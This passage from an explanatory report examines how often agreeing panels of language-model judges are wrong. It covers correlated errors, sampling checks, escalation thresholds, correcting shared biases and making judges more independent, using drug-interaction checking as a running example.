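5. Check a random sample of the accepted answers too, including unanimous ones.
6. Repeat the measurement when the models, the instructions or the kind of question changes.

The votes of Kohli's nine judges on 1,000 sentence pairs can serve as an example of such a record.

| Vote | Items | Majority was right | Expected if judges were independent |
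|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 0 | 319 | 90.9% | over 99.9% |
| 8 to 1 | 178 | 78.7% | 99.9% |
| 7 to 2 | 132 | 62.9% | 99.1% |
| 6 to 3 | 144 | 64.6% | 94.4% |
| 5 to 4 | 116 | 46.6% | 72.1% |

*The judges chose among three labels. On the remaining 111 items, they used all three.*

If the evaluator accepted all 319 unanimous verdicts unchecked, she would let through about 29 errors (319 × 0.091). Accepting the 8-to-1 verdicts as well would save 178 checks but let through about 38 more errors. If she checked all 681 divided verdicts, and the checks were always right, she would correct 251 of the panel's 280 errors.

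The same policy would take much less work with Liu's panel on MATH-500. The models were divided on only 75 of the 500 problems, and checking those would catch 20 of the 22 errors.

How much to check also depends on how harmful a mistake would be. When 9.1% of unanimous verdicts are wrong, checking them is worthwhile if an error would be more than about 11 times as bad as having to do a check. Missing a dangerous combination of medicines is almost certainly that bad. Sasahara and colleagues also advise keeping a minority's warning visible if it concerns a serious risk. If eight models classify the medicines as safe and one lists a specific interaction, the evaluator should look up that interaction regardless of how often 8 to 1 majorities are right.

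She needs to check a sample of the unanimous verdicts because she can't tell from the vote which ones are wrong. If she checked 60 of the 319, she would expect to find five or six errors and could infer that the rest contained about 24 more. Even if she found none in a sample that small, the error rate could still be as high as 5%.

### When the known answers are too easy or do not exist

Rates measured on easy questions can be far off for harder ones. If the evaluator measured Liu's panel on MATH-500 and then used it for olympiad problems, she would expect about two errors among the 360 unanimous answers, but there were 27.

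The share of unanimous answers fell from 85% to 53% between the two tests, so she could have inferred that the new problems were harder. She could not have inferred the error rate from that share, because the panel was unanimous about as often on MMLU-Pro as on OlympiadBench, but its unanimous answers were wrong four times as often on MMLU-Pro.

The rates can also change if the chatbot gets worse, even when the questions stay the same. Suppose a panel unanimously approves 80% of correct answers and 10% of incorrect ones. If 90% of the chatbot's answers are correct, a unanimous approval is right 98.6% of the time. If only half are correct, that falls to 88.9%. The evaluator should therefore keep separate records for approvals and rejections, and update them when the quality of the answers changes.

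Even without known answers, the models' votes can set a minimum error rate, though not a maximum. At most one of several conflicting answers can be right, so at least as many judges are wrong as there are judges outside the largest group. In Kohli's data, this count shows that the average judge was wrong on at least 19% of items. The true figure was 32%. The count was too low because it treats the largest group as right every time.

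The evaluator therefore needs some answers from outside the panel, for example by asking pharmacists to judge a random sample of her real cases. Liu proposes a model that gets more out of a small sample and estimates that a few hundred questions with known answers are enough. It uses the models' average accuracy (*a*), the correlation between their errors (*r*), and the share of wrong answers that fall on the most popular wrong answer (*s*). After *j* models have been wrong about a question:

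**chance that the next model is also wrong = ((1 − a) × k + j) / (k + j), where k = 1/r − 1**

Suppose *a* is 0.7, *r* is 0.4 and *s* is 0.8. The first of four models is wrong on 30% of questions. When it is wrong, the second is also wrong 58% of the time. When both are wrong, the third is wrong 70% of the time, and when all three are wrong, the fourth is wrong 77% of the time. So all four are wrong on about 9% of questions. They all choose the most popular wrong answer in 0.8⁴, or 41%, of those cases. The panel therefore agrees on this wrong answer on about 3.8% of questions, compared with 0.3% if the errors were independent.

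A more detailed version, which allows for several popular wrong answers, predicted the panel's accuracy on seven tests with an average error of 2.8 percentage points. It did worst on AIME 2025, where it predicted 53% and the panel scored 43%. That test has only 30 problems, so chance may explain the gap, but an evaluator should be cautious about using its predictions for very hard questions.

### Rules for passing a case on

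An escalation rule sets when a judge should pass a case to a stronger judge or a person. Jung, Brahman and Choi (*Trust or Escalate*, 2024) designed one for models that predict which of two answers people would prefer. They estimate a model's confidence by prompting it several times with different examples of human preferences, to simulate several annotators, and measuring how much its predictions agree. The system accepts a cheap model's prediction if that model is confident enough. Otherwise it passes the case to a stronger model, and it gives no verdict if no model is confident enough.

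The user first chooses how often the accepted verdicts may disagree with people, such as 10% of the time. To set the confidence threshold, the researchers use cases that people have already judged, starting with a very strict threshold and lowering it step by step, stopping before the upper confidence limit on the disagreement rate exceeds 10%. For example, 12 disagreements in 200 cases give an upper limit of about 9%, so the threshold passes. With 16 disagreements, the limit is about 11%, so the threshold fails even though the observed rate is 8%.

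With these settings, the method has at least a 90% chance of choosing a threshold that meets the target. In a test on summaries, it met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random divisions of the data, but to do so it gave a verdict on only 56% of cases.

The evaluator could use the vote split as her measure of confidence, because the method works with other measures as long as disagreement tends to rise as the threshold falls. If her record looked like Kohli's, the upper limit on the error rate for unanimous verdicts would be about 11.5%, so she could not guarantee a rate below 10% even if she accepted only those verdicts.

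The guarantee covers only agreement with most people, who can be wrong about medicines too. It also applies to accepted verdicts as a whole, so the system could do much worse on a small group, such as questions about rare drugs. And it requires new cases to come from the same population as the ones used to set the threshold. Jung and colleagues tested what happens when this condition is violated by setting thresholds on answers from some chatbots and applying them to answers from others. The method still met its targets more than 90% of the time, but the test did not deliberately make the questions harder.

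Escalation also helps only if the next judge is better at the difficult cases. Ding simulated sending GPQA and AIME questions to a larger model whenever a smaller one was inconsistent. The best version answered 36% of the questions correctly, while GPT-4.1 mini alone answered 40% correctly. The larger GPT-4.1 was more consistent but no more accurate, so it was a poor choice for the hard cases.

Liu tested a rule that asks two models first and asks two more only if they disagree. On MATH-500, it matched the accuracy of the full panel with an average of 2.2 calls per problem instead of four. The matching accuracy is weak evidence that agreement between two models is safe to accept. Once two of four models agree, the other two can at most produce a tie, so the smaller and larger panels will nearly always give the same answer.

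### Correcting for what the judges share

Another approach is to estimate the errors that the judges share and remove them. If three of the five models scoring the chatbot's answers favour long ones, the average score will favour long answers too. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that tries to separate quality from shared influences like this without known answers.

Their method starts with the inverse covariance matrix of the scores, which describes how two judges' scores are related after accounting for the other judges. In the version for numerical scores, they split it into two parts:

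**inverse covariance = direct links between judges − effect of hidden factors**

Direct links between judges should be few, while a hidden factor such as quality or length can affect many judges at once. If the scores from the three models that give long answers higher scores rise and fall together in a way the other two models' scores do not, the method can detect a second factor. It then weights the judges' scores by how they relate to quality. Zhao and colleagues report that this reduced error by up to 26.8% across 12 public tests.

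They also prove that the method can recover the hidden factors from enough data, but only under strong conditions. The version for numerical scores requires the factors to be independent, differ in strength and affect the judges in sufficiently different patterns. The version for yes-or-no verdicts requires three groups of judges whose remaining errors are independent once the hidden factors are fixed. If all five judges favoured length as strongly as quality, their scores would not be enough to separate the two.

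Even when the method finds the factors, it must still identify which one is quality. By default it chooses the one with the strongest shared effect, so if length affects the judges more than correctness does, it will treat length as quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings to prevent this, but the evaluator would then again need some known answers. Kohli doubts that such methods could help his panel much, but he did not test CARE.

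### Making the judges more independent

Choosing models from different developers helps somewhat. In Liu's tests, the average correlation between errors was 0.68 for repeated answers from one model, 0.52 for different models in the Qwen family, and 0.47 for models from different families. Kohli calculates that halving the correlation in his panel to about 0.20 would make the panel equivalent to 3.5 independent votes, up from 2.2. Changing developers alone is unlikely to achieve that, since it made little difference in his data.

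The evaluator should also keep the judges from seeing one another's verdicts. Sasahara and colleagues cite experiments in which language models answered questions correctly alone but got them wrong after seeing simulated peers agree on a different answer. It may also help to hide the chatbot's answer and ask each model to solve the problem from scratch. On AIME 2024, a panel that did this led to a correct choice on 17 problems, while a model that scored its own 12 solutions chose correctly on nine. But the two setups differed in both method and models, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from hiding the answer.

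Agreement among models should be stronger evidence when each model reads different sources. For example, one could read the official drug label, another clinical trials and a third reports of side effects. Liu and Kohli gave every model the same material, so their results don't show how well this would work. It would fail if all three sources relied on the same original study.

Some answers can be tested directly. In Liu's experiment, four models wrote code for 164 programming problems, and Liu compared how their programs behaved on the same inputs. All four behaved identically on 147 problems, and 95.2% of those programs passed a separate set of tests. On the rest, only 52.9% passed. Still, about seven of the 15 failures were among the unanimous programs, and only the separate tests exposed them. Drug interactions are harder to test, though a program could at least look up both medicines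 in a database that the models did not write.

A pharmacist can add an independent judgment too, but only if she gives it before seeing the vote. Tsuchiya and Baba found that people who know a panel is unanimous often abandon correct answers. If the evaluator sends the pharmacist a case with a note that nine models voted "safe", she may repeat the panel's opinion instead of giving her own.
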